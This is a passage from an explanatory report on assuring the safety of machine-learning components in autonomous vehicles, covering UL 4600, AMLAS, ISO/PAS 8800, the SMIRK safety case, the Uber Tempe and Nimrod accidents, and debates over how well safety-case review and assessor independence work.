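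The assessor also has to ask what each rate is a percentage of. A detector might miss 5% of pedestrians in single images but almost none over a whole approach, or it might miss the same 5% of people in every image. False positives are harder still. The usual formula divides them by all the cases in which the right answer was "nothing there":

false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

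A photograph contains no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent, so nobody can count the true negatives. Engineers often report false positives per image instead. Even at one per 1,000 images, a detector that processes ten images a second would produce 36 false positives an hour.

UL 4600 sets no limit for either rate. Its machine-learning clauses also cover training and test data, robustness to variations in the input, and changes after release. A maker needs a more detailed method to produce the evidence for all this.

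### AMLAS, step by step

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for building a safety case for a learned component. It mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of written argument based on a template, and together these pieces form the safety case. Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

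In stage 1, which sets the scope, the team decides which of the whole vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet. In the York example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. The component may need to do less if a radar or a human driver provides a backup, but the team must also consider that drivers can trust automation too much.

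**Stage 2: requirements for the model.** Engineers cannot measure safety directly on a model, so they translate the safety requirement into quantities they can measure. The York examples include detecting a person in a defined area with at least 93% accuracy and placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. To meet the robustness requirements, the detector must also work across the expected range of lighting and for people in any pose. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but both errors count equally in a plain accuracy figure.

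The team then checks that meeting these numbers would make the vehicle safe. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a component that meets the requirements exactly and see whether the simulated car hits anyone.

In stage 3, the team writes requirements for the data under four headings, including relevance and completeness. Relevant data for a car is collected from the height of its cameras, not from the air. Complete data covers the ways the surroundings vary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which make 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical data sets will have gaps, but the team has to find them and explain why they are tolerable.

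Accuracy concerns the labels. In one study of eye scans, the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Balance concerns how the examples are distributed. A model for predicting kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of patients were male, although hospitals would use it for women too.

The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train the component on the first and test their own work with the second. They never see the third, the verification data, because they might otherwise correct the particular failures found with it and leave similar ones in place.

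**Stage 4: training.** Developers usually build several models and record why they chose each one's type, settings and detection threshold. They reject models that have fitted the training examples too closely and do badly on the internal test data. Several candidates may pass, with one better at finding cyclists and another at finding children, so choosing between them can be a safety decision.

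**Stage 5: verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the model fail, using hard cases such as fog combined with a dirty lens. They may also use formal verification, which is mathematical proof that the model has a stated property. A common property is local robustness, which *Safety* defines like this:

if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here x is one picture, x′ is a slightly altered version, d measures the difference between them, and f is the model's answer. A proof shows that no alteration smaller than ε changes the answer for that picture. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can infer little about how the model performs in rain from a guarantee against pixel changes below 0.06.

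Proof is more useful when engineers can state the right behaviour precisely. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. Researchers proved that the network gives no inconsistent alerts in certain regions of its input. Such a system takes inputs like distance and speed, so engineers don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels.

**Stage 6: deployment.** Engineers put the model into the vehicle and test the combination in realistic scenarios. They predict the model's errors, record them in a log and design the vehicle to tolerate them. For example, the vehicle might accept a detection only if it appears in most of a series of images. They also monitor whether their assumptions hold. If they verified the detector only in daylight, the vehicle can use a light sensor to detect when it is too dark and hand control back to its driver.

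AMLAS gives an auditor a document to inspect for nearly every decision, but it leaves the team responsible for the whole vehicle to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its safety argument also includes the explicit assumption that this team got the original safety requirements right.

### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO published a specification for learned components in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. Experts from 17 countries worked on it, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It builds on the two existing car standards. Engineers apply adapted parts of ISO 26262 to malfunctions of the AI, such as those caused by software faults, and extend the methods of ISO 21448 to cases where the AI works as built but performs too poorly.

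Engineers first define the AI element and its place in the vehicle. They derive its safety requirements, choose an architecture and development measures, and specify the data. They then verify and validate the element, analyse how it could contribute to an accident, and plan what to do after release. They also have to justify their confidence in the software tools used for training. An assurance argument brings the evidence together, much as in AMLAS.

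ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model for tracing poor performance to its origin. UL Solutions gives the example of a car that fails to detect an animal on the road. Engineers find that the model missed the animal because the training data contained none of that kind, and that the data lacked it because the data specification had left it out. The animal's appearance triggers the failure, but the cause is the gap in the specification, so collecting more pictures of the animals already specified would not help.

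Aviation has moved more slowly towards a standard for machine learning. Makers of ordinary aircraft software follow DO-178C, under which they trace requirements through to code and tests, so a neural network causes the same trouble as under ISO 26262. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency started with a concept paper, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning, limited to applications that assist a person. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working together on one for learned software, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

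Aviation engineers commonly begin with a numerical safety objective, which could supply the limit missing from UL 4600 and AMLAS. Suppose a system that brakes for obstacles on a runway may miss one in 10,000. It takes ten pictures during the approach and brakes if it detects the obstacle in any of them. If misses in different pictures are independent, the tolerable miss rate per picture, q, is:

q^10 = 1 ÷ 10,000, so q ≈ 0.40

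If the detector's misses are independent across the ten pictures, a detector that misses 40% of the time would be good enough. But if the obstacle is hard to see because it is the same colour as the runway, the detector may miss it in all ten. In the extreme case, where the ten answers are always the same, the miss rate q has to be 0.0001. The required miss rate differs by a factor of 4,000 depending on whether the misses are independent, so an auditor should ask for evidence of independence before looking at the detector's score.

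### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a full safety case for a learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built in a simulator. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. They released the software and its safety case for others to reuse, but warned against installing SMIRK in a real vehicle.

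When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, another network checks whether the image is too unlike the training data to trust. Simple written rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

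The project team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which might well be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It could also brake for a "ghost", which might be fatal too, and which the driver would have almost no chance to counteract. The team set numerical targets for objects that the radar had flagged:

| Measurement | Target |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 m | 93% |
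| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | No more than 7% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | No more than 0.1% |
| Runs of five images with more than one miss | No more than 1% |
| Error in a pedestrian's position | No more than 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second |

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which explains the 80-metre range. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians independently in each image would fail the target for runs of five images, because more than one miss would occur in about 4% of runs, four times the limit.

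The origin of the 93% is less satisfactory. Borg and colleagues took it from the illustrative example in AMLAS, then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. Those checks can show that a detector with 93% accuracy works in the simulator, but Borg and colleagues did not derive the figure from the number of injuries people would tolerate.

Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operational design domain very small. SMIRK drives on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and walks or runs in a straight line. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents and data sets, and the project took two years.

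The simulator generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, using eight human figures who crossed the road or moved along it at different speeds, angles and distances. The team gave three of the figures to the developers for training, two to internal testing and three to verification. This split makes it harder for the detector to pass the final test by memorizing the figures. But the only child was in the verification set, so the developers trained the detector only on adults. The simulator also had no girls or female road workers, which limits any claim that SMIRK works equally well for everyone.

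The evidence on ghost braking is weaker. The team used 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road, and only 40 of these were for verification. Even passing all 40 would not rule out a failure rate of about 7%, if the trials were independent. These scripted trials also differ only in shape, direction and distance, whereas real roads have dogs, bins and blowing plastic sheets. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such negative examples among their main lessons.

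They also warn about the formula developers use to choose between trained models. It combines misses, false positives and other errors into one score, so its weights determine how many extra false positives the team will accept to avoid missing a person. An auditor who sees only the chosen model's results cannot tell that somebody made this tradeoff.

### Auditing a pedestrian detector

Suppose a company seeking approval for a driverless shuttle reports that its detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians overall. The company's own requirement is to miss no more than 1% of any group of pedestrians that the shuttle will commonly meet. The overall rate is below that limit, but the rate for a particular group could still exceed it.

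The auditor asks for separate results by light, clothing, age and distance. In 99% of cases, the detector finds 99.7% of pedestrians. The other 1% are people in dark clothes at dusk, and it finds only 80% of them:

average = 0.99 × 99.7% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 99.5%

The average is correct, but it doesn't show that the detector misses one in five pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk. Out of 100,000 pedestrians, it would miss about 297 in ordinary conditions and 200 in dark clothes at dusk. The second group makes up 1% of the pedestrians but 40% of the misses. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala makes the same criticism of a single accuracy figure, because the detection rate may be much lower for some kinds of pedestrian than for others.

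An auditor could easily overlook this in a small test. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would include about ten in dark clothes at dusk, and the detector would have an 11% chance of finding all ten. With 10,000 pedestrians, the auditor would expect 20 misses among 100 such people, which is hard to overlook if the company has recorded clothing and light for each picture.

If the company has not recorded them, the auditor can look through the pictures the detector got wrong. About 50 of the 10,000 would be misses, and 20 of those would show somebody in dark clothes at dusk. This can reveal a weak group that nobody had thought of, so the audit does not depend entirely on the original list of requirements. It works only if the group appears in the test data.

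The auditor also needs to check the training records. If photographs from the same walk appear in both the training and verification sets, the detector is in effect being tested on some of its training data. If the company tried 50 models on the verification data and reported the best, luck probably inflated that model's score. In either case, the auditor would need fresh data.

The company now has to deal with dusk. It could add photographs, retrain the detector and repeat the other tests. It could instead add an infrared camera that detects body heat, or stop the shuttle before dusk and show that a light sensor enforces the limit, including under bridges and in storms. A warning based on the detector's own certainty would be a poor substitute because, as Madala points out, a network can give a high probability to an answer that deserves little confidence.

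To show a miss rate below 1% for people in dark clothes at dusk, the company needs about 300 separate encounters with such people, with no misses. A random collection would have to include 30,000 pedestrians to supply that many, so the company should go out at dusk and look for them. Three hundred frames of one person crossing the road wouldn't be enough, because they would mostly repeat a single trial.

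The company cannot do this for every combination of conditions, because at 300 examples each, the 16,856 combinations in the road-sign example would need about 5 million pictures. The auditor has to judge which combinations matter most, based on the shuttle's speed, where it goes and the harm a miss would cause. Two competent auditors might choose differently, and they could not use UL 4600 or AMLAS to settle who was right.

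### A hazard missing from the requirements

Even a thorough audit of a detector can miss a fault in how the vehicle uses the detections. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, published its findings in 2019.

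The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so she was roughly 110 metres away. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and firm braking, the car could have stopped in about 31 metres.

But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along a traffic lane. The investigators found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

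The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, and this used up most of the remaining time. The Board gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of safety drivers.

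A test that counted detected objects would have recorded the detection of Herzberg as a success. A requirement like the York example, which covers pedestrians on or close to a crossing, would not have applied to her. The company could have met that requirement with excellent data and independent verification and still had a car that made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. SMIRK's requirements include people who step into the road at any point, but its safety case does not cover darkness or bicycles.

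The crash supports the sceptics in one respect, since checking a component against its requirements gives little protection when a requirement is missing. But the missing requirement, that the software account for people crossing the road away from crosswalks, would have been easy to write, and an auditor could have noticed its absence by reading the requirements, without testing the software. Madala says engineers tend to assume pedestrians will never cross a highway, although about 18% of American pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways.

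Lists of known hazards can therefore partly replace the missing specification. UL 4600's prompts are one such list, and Radlak and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,470 hazards for computer vision alone. An auditor can use these lists to find hazards that the company missed but other engineers have already thought of. To find hazards that aren't on the lists, the company depends on track tests, supervised driving and reports of near misses.

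### What the National Academies concluded

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, finds that guidance on machine learning in systems where failure can kill has improved, but that engineers still need new standards, regulations and test methods. Some of these should apply to machine learning in general and others to particular industries, and the committee considers it essential that the two fit together.

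Regulators now often investigate after an accident. The committee instead wants makers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use. It also suggests reviewing plans to deploy machine learning the way ethics boards review experiments on people, with further reviews as the work develops.

The committee proposes something like a driving test, in which a car shows a set of skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping already work partly like this. According to Hoss and colleagues, an independent technical service chooses the details of each scenario, such as where a pedestrian or motorcyclist appears near the edge of the car's field of view, so the maker knows the kind of test in advance but not the exact version.

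The National Academies committee thinks test tracks alone cannot cover enough situations. It wants manufacturers to build accurate simulations of the vehicle and its surroundings, and to use the tracks partly to check that those simulations are realistic. A simulated radar, for example, should produce the same false reflections as the real one. SMIRK's geometric shapes illustrate why simulations need to be realistic.

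The committee also wants makers to report crashes and near misses caused by a system misreading its surroundings to a publicly funded, independent body. Experts would update the test scenarios using recent failures and randomly vary the scenarios so makers could not design a system to pass particular cases. For example, if one company's car failed to allow for a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, every other company's car would soon face a similar test.

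These proposals would give auditors a growing set of shared requirements to replace each maker's own list, but the committee did not set a tolerable miss rate. Its report mentions a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, still a draft in 2025, that would turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements for using AI in safety functions.

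## Whether reviewing a safety case finds real faults

Review under UL 4600 protects the public only if the assessor notices errors in the safety case's argument. The delivery robot's safety case did not adequately cover unforecast snow and speeding drivers, but it looked orderly, so a hurried assessor could have approved it.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term only for an argument that explains why a system is safe, and she objects to basing certification on one. People tend to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues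 that a team told to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and adds that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe".

This bias can arise even when the engineers are honest. Suppose the delivery robot misses two cars early in its staged approaches. The engineers find dirt on a lens, clean it and start again, and this time the robot detects all 3,000. They report only the second run, in good faith. If the cause was low sun, the robot still has the fault, and an assessor who sees only the final results has no reason to ask about it.

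Many supporters of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a real danger, and the main disagreement is over what to do about it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

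### Searching for hazards instead

Leveson wants engineers to search for ways a system could cause harm, starting early enough to change the design. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a diagram of what controls what. In the delivery robot, software commands the wheels, cameras send information back to the software, and a remote operator can tell the robot to stop or go.

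The engineers then write down the constraints that prevent accidents, for example that the robot must not enter the road when a vehicle could reach it. Finally, they look for ways the controls could break each constraint. A command, or the information it is based on, might be missing, late or wrong for the situation. If the operator's video runs three seconds behind, the operator could see a gap in traffic and send the robot into the road after the gap has closed. A search for broken parts would miss this danger because every part would be working as built.

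Leveson reports that an assessment of an American missile defence system found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these cases, all the components were operating as intended. In a joint project with Japan's space agency on an unmanned cargo spacecraft, STPA also found causes of accidents that fault tree analysis had missed.

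These results are useful, but they come from the method's inventor, and a longer list of possible problems does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The Japanese project also compared two ways of finding hazards, not STPA with a safety case, and a company can use both. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* (Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani) joins STPA to GSN, a common notation for drawing safety arguments. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends structured safety arguments for autonomous vehicles and suggests STPA for working out their requirements.

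In an email discussion among engineers, titled *NYTimes* after a newspaper article, Les Chambers and Leveson (2014) disagreed about whether a required procedure avoids the bias. Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, argued that any developer can select the evidence it gives a regulator, and that a team can hold a review or run a test and produce "beautiful paperwork" without learning much about the product. Leveson answered that a required process does avoid the bias, because a company following it does not choose which information to give the regulator.

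Chambers has the stronger argument. A team using Leveson's method, STPA, still has to decide which scenarios are realistic enough to pursue, and if it wants to finish, it can dismiss the awkward ones. STPA does have an advantage over a safety case, in which a short list of dangers can look like success. The team's task in STPA is to find dangers, so a short list looks like poor work.

### The Nimrod safety case

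In 2005, engineers completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, and concluded that it was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was that fuel touched a very hot pipe low in the fuselage, in a bay with no automatic fire suppression.

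Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the British government. The review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The people who prepared the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review found that proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

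Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), described how work on the safety case went wrong. The work took four years, but nobody at the aircraft's home base took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

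BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. All three organisations therefore had a chance to notice that fuel could reach a hot pipe.

Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process behind them rather than whether they were right. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, saying that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

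The Nimrod case closely fits Leveson's objection, since the engineers began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. But Leveson goes too far when she says in her slides that the investigation mainly blamed the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, including a poor design, decades of fuel leaks that people had come to accept, and budget cuts. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommends that the military keep them but shorten them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases".

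The dangerous design was also much older than the safety case, so the air force had already failed to find it with whatever methods it relied on before 2001. One disaster cannot show how often review fails, because safety cases that work do not lead to public inquiries.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers could test review directly by inserting known faults in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. Agreement between reviewers would also be informative. Suppose two people working separately find 12 and 10 faults, with six in common. A standard estimate puts the total at:

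12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they have found 16, so about four remain. If both reviewers have the same blind spot, the true number is higher.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA's Graydon and Holloway (2016), describes a narrower experiment by Cyra and Górski. Cyra and Górski divided 31 master's students into three groups, each working on a different kind of argument step. Given ratings for the supporting claims, the students rated their confidence in the conclusion on a five-point scale. Later they rated some of the same conclusions again.

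The students' second ratings differed from their first by a root-mean-square average of 0.62 to 1.03 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of step. (This kind of average gives large differences extra weight.) It would be 0.62 if 38% of the ratings moved by one point and the rest stayed the same, and 1 if every rating moved by one point. Changes of this size could easily turn an acceptance into a rejection.

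These results suggest that a single reader's judgement is inconsistent, but the readers were students who saw only a few short examples. The figures compare each student's answers with their own earlier ones, so they do not show whether reviewers agree with each other or how many faults the students would have caught.

Graydon and Holloway also describe a survey by Nair and colleagues, who presented a new assessment method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. The experts had only watched a presentation, so the survey measured how promising the method sounded to them.

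Evidence about whole industries is no stronger. Leveson stated in 2011 that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, but she gave no source. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety-case rules for British offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, saying the published North Sea data do not support it. Leveson herself wrote in 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation is "dicey at best".

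Wilkinson prefers a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that British safety-case rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. But the review collected perceived benefits, and some companies doubted that these justified the cost.

Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. Over a century it would have about five instead of ten, but even if safety cases did nothing, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer.

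There is very little evidence that review catches bad arguments, and people on both sides of the debate over safety cases say so. Leveson writes that there is "almost no evidence" that safety cases are effective. Wilkinson agrees that there have been few rigorous studies, and Habli and colleagues point out that one could ask whether any safety activity is effective. UL 4600 relies on assessors' judgement, but there is no good data on how often that judgement is right.

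### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to make review less dependent on a reader's impression by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and the failure to capture uncertainty among the main criticisms of safety cases. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. They repeated the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results still made sense.

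One method, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked statements with probabilities attached. The analyst estimates how likely the supporting statements are to be true, and how likely the conclusion is for each combination of true and false supporting statements. Software then calculates the overall probability of the conclusion.

The published example has two supporting claims:

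- Claim: Hazard A has been eliminated.
- Claim: Hazard B has been eliminated.
- Conclusion: System S is safe.

The conclusion follows only if no hazards other than A and B matter, so the network also includes the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When that confidence is 85%, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Raising it to 99.9% gave 90.0% confidence in the system's safety, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.4%. An analyst who thought the team had almost certainly overlooked a hazard would still report 86% confidence that the system was safe.

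The arithmetic shows why. If c is the confidence that the list is complete, all three results fit this formula:

confidence in safety = c × 90.0% + (1 − c) × 86.4%

The 86.4% is in effect the chance that the system is safe when the list is incomplete. Nobody has measured this chance, and nothing in the two claims justifies such a high figure. The answer depends heavily on it. If an analyst used 20% instead, the original example would give 79.5%, and the version with the distrusted list would give about 20%.

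Another method, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores how far the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Graydon and Holloway expanded its example to 21 hazards and then replaced the good evidence for one hazard with bad evidence:

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain | Method's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 | Acceptable |
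| The same, with bad evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
| The same, with 19 well-supported hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 | Unacceptable |

The sufficiency score for the one hazard fell by 0.75, but the overall score fell by only about 0.04. If the hazard were the delivery robot's failure to detect cars, good evidence about its battery, lid and wheels would hide the problem. In the last row, the verdict reverses only because the engineers described 19 hazards as one, while the system and the evidence stayed the same.

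A third method records how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. It would treat a robot that often scratches parcels and very rarely hits people as equally safe as one that very rarely scratches parcels and often hits people. Both robots have one common failure and one rare one, and one of the two is mild and the other severe.

Graydon and Holloway found misleading results like these for nine of the 12 methods. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example they could repeat and the third had an example they could not usefully alter. They kept the original weights and rules wherever possible, so that the methods' supporters could not easily blame the results on the settings.

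Their examples show that the methods can mislead, but not how often they would in practice. A supporter could reply that a method works well on average, and Graydon and Holloway suggest ways to test this. If it does, different people applying the method to the same argument should get similar scores. Scores should also stay close when engineers write different but acceptable arguments for the same system, and systems with low scores should have more accidents. The last test is difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

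Denney and Pai, who helped develop one of the 12 methods, have since tried calculating confidence from the system's own behaviour. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, say that earlier methods are hard to validate because they rely on subjective data. They studied an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. They used simulated taxiing to build a model that estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

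Engineers can check this number by measuring where the aircraft goes, but they cannot check an opinion about an argument that way. However, the number covers only one claim. Asaadi and colleagues leave out obstacles on the runway, so a reviewer still has to notice that the safety case needs a claim about obstacles.

### Counter-arguments, prompts and field data

Supporters of safety cases propose several remedies for confirmation bias. Wilkinson recommends a strong regulator that challenges the safety case, as in British and Australian offshore oil. Leveson doubts that the United States could find or pay for enough people able to do this. Others would change the safety case to include the reasons for doubting it.

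Engineers call such a reason a defeater. In another message in the *NYTimes* discussion, an engineer proposed "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and suggested turning the safety case into an argument that the system is unsafe. People would then treat the safety case's claims like scientific hypotheses, accepting them only after serious attempts to refute them.

A safety argument can improve when somebody has the job of attacking it. For example, a reviewer might object to the claim that the delivery robot detects vehicles at 106 metres, because the test road had a clear view while parked vans line the streets in town. The company could answer by measuring the view at every crossing and removing those where it is too short. The reviewer could reply that a van may park at one of the remaining crossings tomorrow. The company would then need a new claim, that the robot checks how far it can see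 before leaving the kerb, and new tests to support it.

If the company's own engineers write the objections, they may choose ones they can already answer. People who work with the product are a better source. The Nimrod's ground crews would have been well placed to ask what happened when fuel leaked near hot pipes. Objections also help only if they can stop approval. The Nimrod safety case was signed off with 40% of its risks unresolved, and more objections would not have helped if officials were willing to approve it anyway.

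Lists of past failures, such as UL 4600's prompt elements, make it harder for a team to avoid an awkward subject, because the assessor can ask for its answer to each item. A new failure can also become a new prompt. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a bus with a joint in the middle. Its software detected the back half of the bus but ignored it and tracked only the front half, so the robotaxi drove into the back. Any company can now ask how its own software handles a jointed bus. However, a team's answers to the items on a list can be as biased as its answers to any other question.

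Field data is harder to dispute. After the bus crash, the company could not sensibly keep claiming that its software tracked every vehicle ahead. Stating in advance which measurements would disprove a claim also makes it harder for a company to explain them away. But field data may reveal a fault only when somebody gets hurt.

The people responsible also have to act on evidence of a fault. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and in 2004 a hot-air duct of the kind involved in the fire ruptured on another Nimrod. The review said this should have been a "wake up call". The engineers finished the safety case a few months later, still treating 30 years of flying as a sign that the aircraft was safe.

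## Who should assess, and who may see the result

Officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case with known risks unresolved, even though an outside company, QinetiQ, had advised on it. A manufacturer using UL 4600 does not need an outside adviser and does not have to show anyone else the result of its assessment.

### The two assessments in UL 4600

Koopman describes two assessments in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team judge the engineering. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, for example by checking that each claim links to its evidence.

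When the self-assessment reaches the claim that the delivery robot detects cars at 106 metres, a sensor engineer should ask whether drivers on those roads keep to 50 km/h. The independent assessor would confirm that a test report exists and that it describes the sensors now on the robot. An assessor who did only that could approve the safety case without noticing that drivers were speeding. Koopman's description dates from 2021, and the 2022 edition of UL 4600 gave the independent assessor a more substantive role. But the people who know the sensors best usually belong to the team whose work they are judging.

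UL 4600 does not require the maker to disclose technical information to the public or to another company. The assessment report covers how far the maker conforms to the standard, but not the contents of the safety case. A town deciding whether to allow the robots could therefore learn that the safety case conforms without learning how many injuries the maker had decided to accept.

### Employees and outsiders as assessors

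An employee can do parts of this job better than an outside assessor. If the delivery company reported only the second run of its staged approaches, an employee with access to the test logs might find the first, but a consultant who receives only the final reports probably wouldn't. An employee can also easily ask an engineer why a threshold changed. Few people understand any one company's software well enough to criticise it, and many of them work for that company or a competitor.

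There are also good reasons for some secrecy. A safety case for a driverless car describes its sensors, the limits of what they can detect and the situations that worry its engineers. Competitors could copy the design, and attackers could use the list of weaknesses to disable the cars. Engineers might also write down fewer doubts if they expected an injured person's lawyer to read them.

An employee who assesses the company's product may face pressure because the company controls their pay and promotion. There is some evidence of this in aviation, where Boeing employees do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The House committee that investigated the two 737 MAX crashes reported in 2020 that 39% of the employees who answered an internal Boeing survey had perceived potential undue pressure.

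Outside firms have a similar problem if the company they assess chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

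A lenient opinion of a safety argument would be harder to expose than a wrong pollution reading, which can be checked with a second meter. The case for ensuring that an assessor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing the client is therefore at least as strong as it is in pollution auditing. UL 4600 does not address who pays the assessor.

Disclosure is a separate choice, and a company can disclose evidence without publishing it. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, an approval authority or its technical service examines the maker's safety documentation before the vehicle goes on sale. Without revealing to competitors how its sensors work, a maker could also publish a short summary giving its accepted injury rate, its operational design domain, the assessor's name and any unresolved objections.

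### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

Waymo has gone further than UL 4600 requires by hiring TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months, and said no other autonomous driving company had completed outside audits of both.

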